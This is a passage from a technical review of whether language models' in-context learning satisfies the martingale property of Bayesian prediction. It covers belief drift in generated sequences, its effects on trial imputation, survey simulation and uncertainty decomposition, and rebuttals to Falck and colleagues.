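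These figures measure only the probability of symbols other than one and zero, so they miss cases where a model keeps writing ones and zeros but its forecast no longer reflects the data. The model also did not generate the lists, and its own output might contain unusual runs that make further lapses more likely. Recording the same probability on sequences the model generates would show whether lapses become more frequent as the drift grows.

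### Instruction tuning

The main evidence that instruction tuning contributes to the violations is a comparison between the larger GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Falck and colleagues describe the two models as generally similar, with instruction tuning as a main difference. GPT-3.5 did worse on coin tosses, and its uncertainty shrank more slowly as it saw more tosses. Falck and colleagues note that this would fit earlier findings that instruction-tuned models have less calibrated uncertainty.

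A plausible reason for such an effect is that pretraining penalises inaccurate probabilities, while instruction tuning rewards responses that people prefer. A model can get better at producing those responses even as its probabilities become less accurate.

Suppose tuning makes a coin forecaster more extreme by raising its odds to the power of 1.2. After 15 heads in 50 tosses, the uniform-prior forecast falls from 0.308 to 0.274. The forecaster then generates fewer heads than its unsharpened forecast implies, which lowers its later forecasts. After 100 generated tosses, the average forecast is about 0.23. $T_1$ would be about 0.02, or three standard errors with 200 paths. Sampling from an exact Bayesian at a temperature of 0.83 would have the same effect, so a tester must sample from the model's unaltered probabilities.

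Sharpening of this kind pushes forecasts away from one half, down for a coin with a bias of 0.3 and up for one with a bias of 0.7. It causes no average drift when the observed heads and tails are balanced. GPT-4 deviated at biases of 0.3 and 0.5, and sharpening alone would not easily explain the deviation at 0.5.

Other results also count against instruction tuning as the main cause, though it may make some violations worse. In the test on normal draws with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, including all those without instruction tuning. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which also had no instruction tuning, drifted strongly on paths of 1,000 tosses.

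Comparing two commercial models also cannot isolate the effect of one training stage, because other things changed between releases. Open models allow a cleaner test because developers often publish versions with and without instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues studied such pairs, and the discounting rates they fitted show no consistent effect of tuning. Discounting was stronger in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B but weaker in the tuned version of Mistral-7B. Running $T_1$ and $T_2$ on both versions of several models, with identical prompts, would show whether drift follows a clearer pattern.

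### Training data

Web text contains few long lists of independent draws, so language models get little training in continuing them. Falck and colleagues tested whether more training on such lists helps by fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 model, which had failed even on short paths. For coin tosses, they used 10,000 sequences with an average length of 75 and drew each coin's bias from the uniform distribution. For patient records, they used 5,000 sequences with an average length of 85 and drew the two disease rates from a Beta(0.5,0.5) distribution.

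The fine-tuned models came closer to satisfying the martingale property but did not pass every check. The improvement is evidence that unsuitable training data contribute to the violations. However, the original model was poor at in-context learning, so fine-tuning may have helped only by teaching it to estimate a frequency, whether or not the data were exchangeable. Fine-tuning a second copy on sequences with a trend or a changing bias would separate this effect from any benefit of exchangeable data.

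The remaining failures may be partly due to length. Each path in the coin test had 150 tosses (50 observed and 100 generated), twice the average length of the training sequences. Much of each path was therefore beyond the lengths on which the model was mostly trained.

Training also penalizes small errors only weakly, and these errors can become visible when the model reads its own output. When the correct forecast is 0.30, a forecast of 0.31 adds only 0.00024 nats per toss to the expected loss, compared with an unavoidable 0.611. If a forecaster always predicts one percentage point above the share of ones in its list, then after 100 observed and 1,000 generated tosses, its average forecast will have risen by another 2.4 points.

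Ye and Namkoong give more evidence that suitable training data are not enough. They trained networks from scratch on linear regression problems whose data points were exchangeable by design. A GPT-2-style network with 9 million parameters predicted poorly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Removing its position encoding improved the predictions, although the network still used causal attention.

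They tried three further ways to encourage exchangeability:

- They shuffled the training examples. For data that are already exchangeable, shuffling leaves the distribution of training sequences unchanged, so it can only add variety when data are limited.
- They added a penalty on the difference between the forecasts for the next point and the one after it. Kim and colleagues' self-consistency loss uses the same idea over longer horizons.
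- They changed the attention mask and combined each input with its answer in a single token. The resulting network had 0.2 million parameters and no position encoding.

The network with the new mask was by far the best at predicting long sequences and at reproducing the exact posterior of the slope. Its success still depended on the training data. The following table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the posterior obtained from generated continuations, where lower is better.

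| Length of training sequences | 1 input | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.653 | 7.959 | 7.188 | 12.606 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 1.087 | 3.641 | 6.187 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.187 |

With one input, training on sequences of 8 points was nearly enough, but with eight inputs the error stayed large until the sequences were much longer. The same architecture can therefore give a good or a very bad posterior, depending on how much of the learning process its training sequences cover.

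The comparison with the GPT-2-style network does not isolate order sensitivity, because the two networks also differ in size and in how they represent a data point. Combining each input and its answer in one token removes the need for position information to match them. The new mask also lets each observed point receive information from earlier ones. A network with several such layers can therefore still depend on order, as the averaging example showed, even though it is called an "exchangeable transformer". Ye and Namkoong measured the distance from exact Bayesian answers instead of drift, so their results show which changes bring a network closer to Bayesian inference overall, but not how much of the gain comes from the martingale property.

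### Averaging over orders

A user who cannot retrain a model can give it the same examples in many orders and average the forecasts. If the average covers every order, it depends only on which points are in the list. This removes order sensitivity completely, but a long list has too many orders to try, so Jayasekera and colleagues average over a random sample of $L$ orders:

$$\bar p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}p\big(y\mid x,\sigma_l(\mathcal D)\big),$$

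where $\mathcal D$ is the set of examples and $\sigma_l$ puts them in a random order. With independently chosen orders, the variance that remains is the original variance divided by $L$. For the 0.0051 that Awada measured in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 orders would reduce the standard deviation from 7 percentage points to about 1.8, and about 200 orders would reduce it to 0.5.

Averaging forecasts over different orders of the same tosses can recover information missing from the forecast for a single order. The constant-weight rule with $a=0.1$ mostly uses the last ten or so tosses. After 15 heads in 50 tosses, its forecasts for different orders have a standard deviation of 0.084. Their average over all orders is 0.301, close to the observed frequency of 0.3, because every toss appears near the end equally often.

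Yet averaging can also create drift. Start the same rule at one half and observe one head, which gives a forecast of 0.55. A second head raises it to 0.595. A head and a tail give 0.495 or 0.505, depending on the order, so the averaged forecast is 0.5. The expected forecast after one imagined toss is now

$$0.55\times0.595+0.45\times0.5=0.55225 .$$

The original rule has an expected forecast of exactly 0.55. Averaging removes its order sensitivity but introduces a small violation of the martingale property. Averaging has no effect on the forecaster that writes a 1 on 5 per cent of tosses, because its forecast is already the same in every order.

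Averaging forecasts over different example orders helps only modestly on some tasks. Awada gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, with eight solved examples in 16 different orders. The probability of the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders. Averaging lowered the log loss slightly and did not change accuracy by more than the margin of error. The averaged forecast got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order, so an unlucky order was rarely the reason for a mistake.

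Like restarting the position numbers, averaging is appropriate only if order is irrelevant to the task.

Averaging addresses only order sensitivity, so Jayasekera and colleagues also discard extra questions whose simulated answers shift the average forecast too much. They acknowledge that passing this filter is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be Bayesian.

Their comparison of different extra questions indicates that drift remains after averaging. On a classification problem, they tried random questions, questions similar to the one of interest, and the same question repeated. Random questions were among those that shifted the forecast least, and repeating the question shifted it more than asking a similar one. Simple copying would not explain this, because if a model leans towards whichever answer it has just drawn, its forecast moves up and down by amounts that cancel on average.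 Some of the measured shift may be noise from the limited number of orders, but noise alone would not obviously produce larger shifts for some types of question than for others.

The original coin experiments support the same conclusion, since the drift remained even though Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed tosses before each path. They did not average the forecast over different orders of all the tosses, observed and generated, before drawing each new one. Averaging would be a stronger remedy for any drift that arises because models treat the end of a list differently from its beginning, but an upward bias that is the same in every order would still accumulate. With 16 orders, 200 paths and 100 tosses per path, it would also require 320,000 forecasts for a single setting.

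## What depends on the property in practice

Belief drift matters when points that a language model has generated go back into the prompt and influence later results. This happens when a model fills in missing data or simulates a group of people, and when someone uses its sample paths to estimate its uncertainty. Drift does not affect someone who asks the model for only one forecast.

### Filling in the rest of a clinical trial

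Falck and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain why the property matters. A drug company compares a new headache medicine with ibuprofen in 100 patients, 50 in each arm, and records whether each patient is free of symptoms four hours after treatment. Halfway through, the company considers stopping early. It gives the results from the first 50 patients to a language model, which may also have learned something about ibuprofen in training, and has the model generate the other 50 patients one at a time. It adds each generated patient to the prompt before the model generates the next. The company repeats this $J$ times and continues the trial if the new drug's advantage over ibuprofen, averaged across the $J$ completed trials, exceeds a threshold.

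By design, the order of the patients carries no information about the drug. A model's forecast for patient 100 should therefore be the same, on average, whether or not the model first generates patients 51 to 99. If it isn't, the company's decision may depend on the order in which a program fills in the empty rows.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the company has results for 25 patients in each arm and will continue if the average advantage exceeds 10 percentage points. The model's first forecasts equal the observed rates, 60 per cent for the new drug and 48 per cent for ibuprofen. With each further patient it generates in an arm, its average forecast falls by 0.2 points for the new drug and rises by 0.2 points for ibuprofen.

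| | Symptom-free, new drug | Symptom-free, ibuprofen | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, 25 per arm | 15 (60%) | 12 (48%) | 12 points |
| Completed without drift, 50 per arm | 30 (60%) | 24 (48%) | 12 points |
| Completed with drift, 50 per arm | 29.4 (58.8%) | 24.6 (49.2%) | 9.6 points |

The drift would make the company stop a trial it would otherwise continue, although the evidence is the same 50 real patients. Generating more completed trials would not help, because a larger $J$ only makes the estimate of the 9.6 points more precise. The drift would also be hard to detect, because with 200 paths $T_1$ would miss it in either arm slightly more than half the time.

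Falck and colleagues call this kind of drift an introspective hallucination. An ordinary hallucination is a false statement about the world, but a tester can detect an introspective one without knowing how well the drug works. A model that never drifts may still be wrong about the drug. Falck and colleagues consider the trial perhaps the simplest decision that requires several steps of reasoning, and suggest looking for similar behavior when models write out their reasoning before answering.

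If the martingale property holds, the company can calculate the average advantage from the 50 results and the first forecast in each arm, without generating patients. Generated patients are useful for other questions, such as how likely the finished trial is to show an advantage of at least 20 points, but the martingale property alone does not make these answers reliable. In the invented trial, a forecaster that keeps the rates fixed at 60 and 48 per cent gives a probability of about 16 per cent. One that updates the rates after each generated patient, as in the Bayesian bootstrap, gives about 24 per cent. Both forecasters satisfy the martingale property, so the company would also have to check how strongly the generated patients depend on one another.

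### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey participants. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* applies Falck and colleagues' argument to studies that generate respondents one at a time, keeping earlier ones in the context. The model should update its forecast as it generates respondents, so the 200th respondent can differ from the 20th. But before it generates any, its forecasts for the two should be the same. If the respondents have different backgrounds, this applies to forecasts for the same background. Forecasts for a farmer and a student may differ, but the average forecast for the farmer should not depend on the farmer's place in the list.

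The paper warns that a violation could seriously bias research findings. Its evidence for drift comes from experiments by Falck and colleagues that did not include survey questions, so it does not show how large the bias would be in a survey.

The paper's main safeguard is to generate each respondent independently, with no earlier output in the context. Argyle and colleagues did this in 2023 by creating one simulated subject for each written life story. Independent generation removes the drift because every answer comes from a first forecast. The paper also recommends randomizing item order, keeping the sampling settings fixed and repeating the simulation with new random seeds.

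These precautions make the sample consistent but not necessarily accurate. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent when only half the real population would say yes. A thousand independent simulated respondents would give a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 63 per cent, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The paper points to a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) for avoiding this false precision, which uses human data to limit how many simulated answers count towards the interval.

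The paper also describes a replication project that used Claude 3.5 to simulate more than 19,000 participants. The simulations reproduced about 76 per cent of the known main effects but only 27 per cent of the interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A model can make such errors even if its forecasts satisfy the martingale property exactly.

### Checking whether a model suits a task

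Generated data can also help a user decide whether to trust a model with a task. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) adapt the posterior predictive check, which statisticians use to test whether a Bayesian model fits its data. The check compares how surprising real data and the model's own simulated data are under the model.

The user sets aside some real data as a test set, $Z^{\text{test}}$. The check then draws a parameter $\theta$ from the posterior and simulates a replica data set, $Z^{\text{rep}}$, from it. A discrepancy function $g$ measures how poorly $\theta$ explains a data set. Jesson and colleagues use the average negative log probability per token. The p-value is the probability that the replica fits at least as poorly as the test set:

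$$p_{\text{ppc}}=\iint \mathbf{1}\big\{g(Z^{\text{rep}},\theta)\ge g(Z^{\text{test}},\theta)\big\}\;p(Z^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid Z_{1:n})\;dZ^{\text{rep}}\,d\theta .$$

A value near zero means that the real data are more surprising than almost all the data the model would produce itself.

A language model does not provide a $\theta$ to draw, so Jesson and colleagues replace $\theta$ with a long generated data set. For a Bayesian model, an infinite sequence of generated points determines $\theta$, by Doob's 1949 result, so conditioning a forecast on the whole sequence is the same as conditioning it on $\theta$. Jesson and colleagues call the resulting quantity the martingale predictive p-value and prove that it equals $p_{\text{ppc}}$.

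The proof requires the data to be independent and identically distributed given $\theta$, and different values of $\theta$ to imply different distributions. It also requires the log probability of any finite data set to have a finite average magnitude under the prior, along with two technical conditions on the spaces involved. These conditions describe an exchangeable Bayesian model, so the theorem assumes the behavior that the martingale tests check for.

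Since nobody can generate an endless list, the practical algorithm stops after $m$ points:

1. Start with the $n$ observed examples and generate $m$ more by predictive resampling.
2. Keep this longer list fixed and generate $n$ new examples from it, independently of one another. These form the replica.
3. Given the list, compute the discrepancies of the replica and the test set.
4. Repeat the process $J$ times and count how often the replica's discrepancy is at least as large as the test set's.

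The share of such runs is the generative predictive p-value. If it falls below a chosen significance level, the user concludes that the model cannot do the task.

Jesson and colleagues also offer a version that takes less compute by setting $m=0$, so it depends only on the observed examples. It uses only next-point forecasts, so drift cannot affect it. However, it cannot separate uncertainty about $\theta$ from noise in the data.

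They illustrate this with two models that both forecast the next value from a nearly standard normal distribution. In the first, the variance of 1 comes from uncertainty about $\theta$, and the noise has a variance of only 0.0001. In the second, the two variances are swapped. For a test value of 0.5, the version of the check that takes less computation gives both models a p-value of about 0.62. The full check gives the second model the same p-value but the first about 0.006, because most plausible values of $\theta$ in the first model are far from 0.5 relative to the noise.

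A low p-value from the full check can mean either that the model is unsuitable or that it needs more examples. Jesson and colleagues consider this an advantage when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. In their polynomial regression tasks, lower p-values from the full check were associated with larger prediction errors, but lower p-values from the version that requires less computation were not.

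### Results on tables, text and images

Jesson and colleagues tested whether the p-value could distinguish tasks a model handles well from tasks it does not. They trained networks with the Llama-2 architecture from scratch for tables and images, and used the pretrained Llama-2-7B for text.

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Functions from random neural networks | Film review sentiment, news topics | House numbers |
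| Unsuitable tasks | Curves from a Gaussian process | Medical question pairs, textual entailment | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects |
| Observed examples ($n$) | 2 to 200 | 4 to 64 | 2 to 8 |
| Generated examples ($m$) | 200 | 10 | 8 |
| Repetitions ($J$) | 40 | 20 | 100 |

In one sentiment example, the model correctly labelled a remark about a formulaic film with too many conflicts as negative every time. In the medical task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the model answered "different" half the time for two almost identical questions about dementia. Its error rate on the medical task as a whole was only slightly better than guessing.

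The full check caught more of the unsuitable tasks, while the version that needs less computation raised fewer false alarms. The full check at a significance level of 0.05 was generally the most accurate. Jesson and colleagues show most of the accuracies as curves and give only modest lower bounds in the text. On the text tasks, the full check's accuracy was above 0.5 at every significance level. On images it was above 0.67, the score a user would get by rejecting every task, since two of the three image collections were unsuitable.

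With 20 repetitions, the p-value is always a multiple of 0.05, so it must be zero to fall below a significance level of either 0.01 or 0.05. The two levels therefore always lead to the same decision on text.

The text experiments also provide little evidence that a generated data set can replace $\theta$. For a coin, generating 10 tosses after 64 observed ones leaves about 86 per cent of the posterior variance unresolved. With the longest prompts, the full check may therefore have differed little from the version that needs less computation. A comparison with an exact Bayesian polynomial regression is more informative. With $m=2$, the p-values were close to those of the version that needs less computation, and with $m=100$ they came closer to those of the exact posterior predictive check. However, the network in that comparison had trained on data from the same Bayesian model, which is a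 much easier case than a general-purpose language model.

The discrepancy is also hard to interpret because it covers every token in an example, including the question. If a model gives "similar" and "different" equal probability on every medical pair, its log loss is 0.693 nats per label on both the true labels and the labels in its own replicas, so random guessing does not lower the p-value. The check could then detect the problem only from the text of the questions. It might also reject a model that could compare real questions well, because the model's generated questions are unlike real ones. Scoring the labels separately would show how much of the result comes from the labels and how much from the questions.

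### When exchangeability is only approximate

Jesson and colleagues assume that the model is exchangeable or approximates an exchangeable distribution. If it is only an approximation, they describe writing the model in terms of a hidden parameter as "a convenient abuse of notation". They do not bound the error from this approximation, and they leave a formal analysis of the error from a finite $m$ to future work.

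Drift can push the p-value in either direction. Suppose a test set has 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the model's first forecast of heads is 0.7. If the generated list also implies a bias of 0.7, the p-value is about 0.54. If the forecast has drifted to 0.8 by the end of the list, the p-value is about 0.01, and the user rejects a model whose first forecast was right. If it has drifted to 0.6, the p-value is about 0.98, because the replicas are less predictable than the real tosses. The model passes the test even though the list implies the wrong bias. A longer list represents $\theta$ more precisely but lets more drift accumulate, so increasing $m$ does not necessarily improve the check.

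The results for Google's Gemma-2-9B may be an example of this problem. The lower-compute version separated the sentiment task from the medical one, but the full check had a high false-alarm rate at every significance level. The generated examples may have drifted, or they may have been more predictable than real text, which would make the replicas fit too well. Measuring how the forecasts change along the generated list would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the lower-compute version is the safer choice for a model that has not passed a martingale test, though it does not detect when the prompt has too few examples.

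### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The drug company might also want to make its forecasts more precise. Results from more patients would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, while reducing the aleatoric uncertainty would require more information about each patient, such as a genetic predisposition. Falck and colleagues give the choice between these two approaches as a second reason to care about the martingale property, because drift makes the split between the two kinds of uncertainty unreliable.

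The coin forecaster that writes a 1 on 5 per cent of tosses is an extreme example. After 15 heads in 50 tosses, its forecast of 0.335 gives the next toss a variance of 0.223. On long paths its forecast always approaches 1, so its martingale posterior has no spread and no randomness remains in the tosses. Both parts of the uncertainty are therefore zero, although they should add up to 0.223. Stopping the paths earlier gives values that depend on the stopping point.

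The extra-question method of Jayasekera and colleagues, which they call variational uncertainty decomposition, avoids long paths. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, examples $\mathcal D$, and an extra question $z$ with generated answer $u$, they calculate the average entropy

$$V(z)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[H\big(p(y\mid x,u,z,\mathcal D)\big)\Big].$$

In an exchangeable model, the generated answer gives information about $y$ only through $\theta$. It therefore cannot reduce the entropy of $y$ by more than knowing $\theta$ would, so $V(z)$ is at least as large as the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting $V(z)$ from the total entropy thus gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

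Each path contains only one generated answer, so drift has little time to accumulate. Their filter limits the drift in that single step by accepting an extra question only if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,z,\mathcal D)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big)<\varepsilon ,$$

where the first forecast is an average over the generated answers. This is a one-step martingale check.

A small $\varepsilon$ can still allow an important error, because a slight drift changes the entropy much more than it changes the divergence. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a coin's bias is 0.308, and so has no epistemic uncertainty, but its forecast falls to 0.298 after any generated toss. The divergence is only 0.0002, yet the entropy falls by 0.008 nats, which the method would count as epistemic uncertainty. That is almost as much epistemic uncertainty as a Bayesian with a uniform prior has after 15 heads in 50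 tosses. A drift towards one half would raise the entropy instead and hide real epistemic uncertainty.

Jayasekera and colleagues tested whether their estimates were useful in a bandit problem with five buttons, one of which had a success probability 0.2 higher than the others. At each turn, a program chose the button with the highest sum of expected reward and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus was a fixed multiple of either the total variance or the epistemic variance. Qwen2.5-14B supplied the expected rewards and the variances.

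Using total variance can make the program choose badly even when its estimates of the success rates are correct. Suppose the best button succeeds with probability 0.8, the others succeed with probability 0.6, and the score adds 5 times the variance to the success probability. The best button then scores $0.8+5\times0.16=1.6$ and the others score $0.6+5\times0.24=1.8$, so the program keeps choosing a worse button. Epistemic variance avoids this because it shrinks as results accumulate. In this setting, it reduced the average loss per choice from 0.151 to 0.092, where 0.2 would mean always choosing a worse button. Epistemic variance gave a lower average loss in four of six settings, and a lower loss in the worst 30 per cent of runs in all six. The averages varied widely between runs, so the improvement in bad runs is the more consistent result.

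The method was less successful at recognizing unfamiliar questions. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 examples from one data set and measured how well its uncertainty separated new questions from the same set from those in another. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings of data sets. Its highest score was 0.780, but three of its scores were below 0.5, which means it tended to be lower for the unfamiliar questions when it should have been higher. Jayasekera and colleagues caution that the data sets may not differ enough for a fair test, which could explain scores near 0.5 but not the lowest, 0.395.

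## Whether a violation shows that the model is not Bayesian

Falck and colleagues conclude from their experiments that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In-context learning on independent and identically distributed data is Bayesian only if the model's forecasts treat the data as exchangeable.
2. Exchangeable forecasts have the martingale property.
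3. The forecasts of the tested models violate the martingale property.
4. Therefore in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Step 2 is a theorem. Step 3 is an empirical claim about models from 2020 to 2023, and the evidence for it is strong on paths of 1,000 coin tosses but much weaker on short ones. Most of the disagreement concerns step 1, which limits the word "Bayesian" to forecasters that treat the order of the data as irrelevant.

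Some limit of this kind is necessary. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, describe a transformer's forecast as a mixture over hidden rules:

$$p(z\mid Z_{1:n})=\int k(z\mid Z_{1:n})\;\Pi(dk\mid Z_{1:n}).$$

Here $k$ is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next token, and $\Pi$ is the posterior over such rules. If the rules are unrestricted, every language model is Bayesian in this sense, because the prior can put all its weight on the rule that the model already follows. No experiment could then refute the claim that a model is Bayesian.

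A model can assign a higher probability to heads at toss 52 than at toss 51 and still obey every law of conditional probability. A violation therefore rules out exchangeable Bayesian models but not others. This counts against Falck and colleagues' statement that a model with a violation is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning".

### Bayesians who expect order to matter

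A Bayesian who thinks each toss may depend on the one before is a simple example. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) defines the matching form of symmetry, Markov exchangeability. A sequence has it if its probability depends only on its first value and on how often each transition from one value to the next occurs. The sequences tails-tails-heads-tails and tails-heads-tails-tails must then be equally likely, since both begin with tails and contain the same three transitions. Heads-tails-tails-tails may have a different probability, although it also contains one head.

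Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such sequences. If every value keeps recurring, a Markov exchangeable sequence behaves as if it were generated by drawing a table of transition probabilities from a prior and then running a Markov chain with that table. The forecaster is as Bayesian as the one with a Beta prior on a coin's bias, but learns a table instead of a single number.

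Suppose that a record of 50 tosses begins and ends with tails and contains 15 heads. Another head followed 9 of the 15 heads, and a head followed 6 of the 34 tails that had a successor. With a uniform prior on each transition probability, the forecast of heads is 10/17 after a head and 7/36 after a tail. The last toss was a tail, so toss 51 is heads with probability 0.194. For toss 52 the probability is

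$$\frac{29}{36}\cdot\frac{7}{37}+\frac{7}{36}\cdot\frac{10}{17}\approx 0.267,$$

and for tosses much further ahead it is about 0.33. This forecaster applies Bayes' rule exactly and violates the martingale property.

Hidden states have the same effect. In the hidden Markov setting of Xie and colleagues, the forecaster infers a concept shared by the examples, but the examples are not independent given that concept. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this Bayesian model strictly falls outside their hypothesis. They reply that Xie and colleagues' further assumptions make its log likelihood close to that of a model with independent examples, and that the proof that the forecaster learns efficiently depends on them. They suggest more generally that a forecaster that learns efficiently from exchangeable data probably has to recognise, at least approximately, that the data are exchangeable.

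A belief in sudden changes can even reproduce the observed drift. Suppose a Bayesian knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, but thinks there is a 0.001 chance before each toss that someone will swap it for a two-headed coin. If the last observed toss was tails, the Bayesian's average forecast of heads rises to 0.367 after 100 generated tosses and 0.743 after 1,000. These figures are the same as those calculated earlier for a model that lapses into runs of ones, so the drift statistics cannot distinguish a malfunction from a coherent belief that the coin may change.

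The objection is therefore logically correct, but it is less clear whether it explains the measurements. In the Markov example, the influence of the last toss fades within about ten tosses, so the average forecast soon stops moving, whereas the forecasts of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B kept drifting over much longer paths. Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed tosses before each path, which destroys any real dependence between neighbouring tosses. Given the average transition counts after shuffling, the Markov forecaster in the example would predict heads with probability 0.311 after a head and 0.317 after a tail, and its average forecast would hardly change.

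A Bayesian would show this drift only if it expected ones to become more common in a list of coin tosses, whether the list so far contained 30, 50 or 70 per cent ones. A belief that the coin is swapped would produce that expectation, but nothing in the data supports it.

A modified test could examine whether the model is a Bayesian that assumes a Markov chain, in which each toss depends on the one before. Given the transition probabilities, the tosses that follow a tail are independent draws from one distribution, so such a model should show no drift among them. A tester could generate long paths and compare the first ten tosses that follow a tail with the next ten, then do the same for tosses that follow a head. If the forecasts drift within these groups too, simple dependence between neighbouring tosses does not explain the drift.

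### Whether a model has to believe its prompt

Falck and colleagues reply to these objections that their prompts describe the tosses as independent and identically distributed. A Bayesian who accepts this description has no reason to expect a trend.

But a sentence in a prompt is also data, and a Bayesian need not take it as certain. A language model learned from text in which descriptions are sometimes false and in which people invent "random" lists by hand. It could reasonably leave some probability for a list that does not match its description. Let $w$ be the probability, given the whole prompt, that the list is not exchangeable after all. The average forecast then changes by

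$$p(Z_{n+k}=1\mid Z_{1:n})-p(Z_{n+1}=1\mid Z_{1:n})=w\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change that the forecaster would expect if the list were not exchangeable.

The equation implies that mild doubt about the prompt would produce a detectable drift only if the suspected trend were large. With 200 paths of 100 tosses, the drift test is likely to detect a steady change of about 0.036 in the forecast. If the forecaster assigns probability 0.1 to the description being wrong, the suspected trend would have to raise the chance of heads by 0.36 over those 100 tosses to produce a change of that size.

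The tested models may well have discounted what the prompt stated, or not used it at all. Gupta and colleagues found that stating a coin's bias in words had little effect on models without instruction tuning. When a prompt gave the variance as one, GPT-3.5 generated numbers with a variance of 0.711. Neither result supports the assumption that a model conditions on everything stated in its prompt.

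An experimenter could keep the data fixed and vary the description, calling the tosses independent and identically distributed in one prompt, saying that the coin is wearing down in another, and giving no description in a third. If the drift changed in the direction each description implies, it would seem to reflect a belief about the process. If all three prompts produced the same upward drift, that interpretation would be much less plausible.

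The distinction often makes no practical difference to a user. For example, a company that randomised its patients knows that their order carries no information. If a language model predicts a trend across those patients, the patient data it imputes will be wrong for that trial, even if its predictions are coherent.

### Unusual priors

Another way to defend the claim that a model is Bayesian is to suppose that it is exchangeable but has an unusual prior. This cannot explain a drift, because every exchangeable model has an expected score of zero on both drift checks, whatever its prior. It could explain a failure on the third check, which measures how quickly the spread of the sample paths shrinks as data accumulate, because the Bernstein–von Mises theorem determines that rate only for priors that meet its regularity conditions. Falck and colleagues call models with such priors "reasonable".

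They answer by comparing small and large samples of the fair coin. GPT-3.5's paths varied too little after few tosses and too much after many, and a prior strong enough to cause the first result would have prevented the second. For instance, a Beta(100,100) prior gives a posterior variance of about 0.0011 after 20 evenly split tosses and 0.0008 after 100, compared with 0.0109 and 0.0024 under the uniform prior, so its posterior is too narrow at both sizes. This reply seems convincing, because a prior that already favors the right answer doesn't produce a wider posterior as the data confirm that answer.

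The reply for Llama-2-7B is weaker. Falck and colleagues argue that its wide spread after many tosses would require the opposite kind of prior, which should also have made the spread much larger after few tosses. But their example of such a prior, Beta(100,100), cannot be right, because it narrows the spread at every sample size.

An exchangeable model can stay unsure without starting out much less sure than usual. One example is a model that assumes a coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. After any evenly split record, the two biases are still equally likely and the posterior variance is 0.01, which is slightly below the uniform-prior value after 20 tosses and about four times that value after 100. However, a tester could recognise this prior because the posterior variance would jump up and down between data sets instead of falling slowly in all of them. A fair coin often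 gives a few more heads than tails, and after 55 heads in 100 tosses the odds are 58 to 1 in favour of the 0.6 bias, with a posterior variance of 0.0007.

Falck and colleagues also argue more generally that any statistical test with useful power has to exclude some strange Bayesian models from the hypothesis it tests, and that a language model matching one of these would be no less worrying than a non-Bayesian one. For example, a forecaster that considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 follows Bayes' rule but is unsuitable for analysing a fair coin.

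### Excess log loss as the standard

No trained network satisfies an equation between probabilities exactly, so a precise enough test will reject every one. Even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found violations in TabPFN, the tabular network whose training data were exchangeable by design. TabPFN also failed a weaker condition that allows small changes between successive forecasts, and a test of an even weaker condition was inconclusive.

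Yet a network that violates the martingale property can still support reasonable statements about uncertainty. For TabPFN, Fortini and colleagues estimate the epistemic variance from how far the forecast moves with each real observation, without generating any data. Their theorem requires only that positive and negative drifts largely cancel. As the number of observations grew, the resulting 95 per cent bands came close to containing the true probability 95 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't justify the same conclusion for Llama-2-7B, because that model's drift on long paths kept the same sign and so did not cancel.

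The most direct published reply to Falck and colleagues is *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, by Chlon, Awada and colleagues, who accept that the tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction but propose a different standard. Online prediction pays a penalty for each outcome, and what matters on this view is how much more a model pays than a Bayesian would. Let $b_t$ be the Bayesian forecast for point $t$, $q_t$ the model's forecast, and $L_n$ the total log loss over $n$ points. If the data come from the Bayesian model $B$, then

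$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[L_n(q)-L_n(b)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_B\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t\,\|\,q_t)\big].$$

The excess log loss is exactly the accumulated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian forecasts to the model's. For example, a forecast of 0.336 where the Bayesian gives 0.308 adds 0.0026 bits. On data from another source, the excess can be negative, because the model may predict better than a Bayesian reference with a poor prior.

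Order sensitivity adds a separate term. Let $q^{g}$ be the forecast when the examples appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^{g})\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0 .$$

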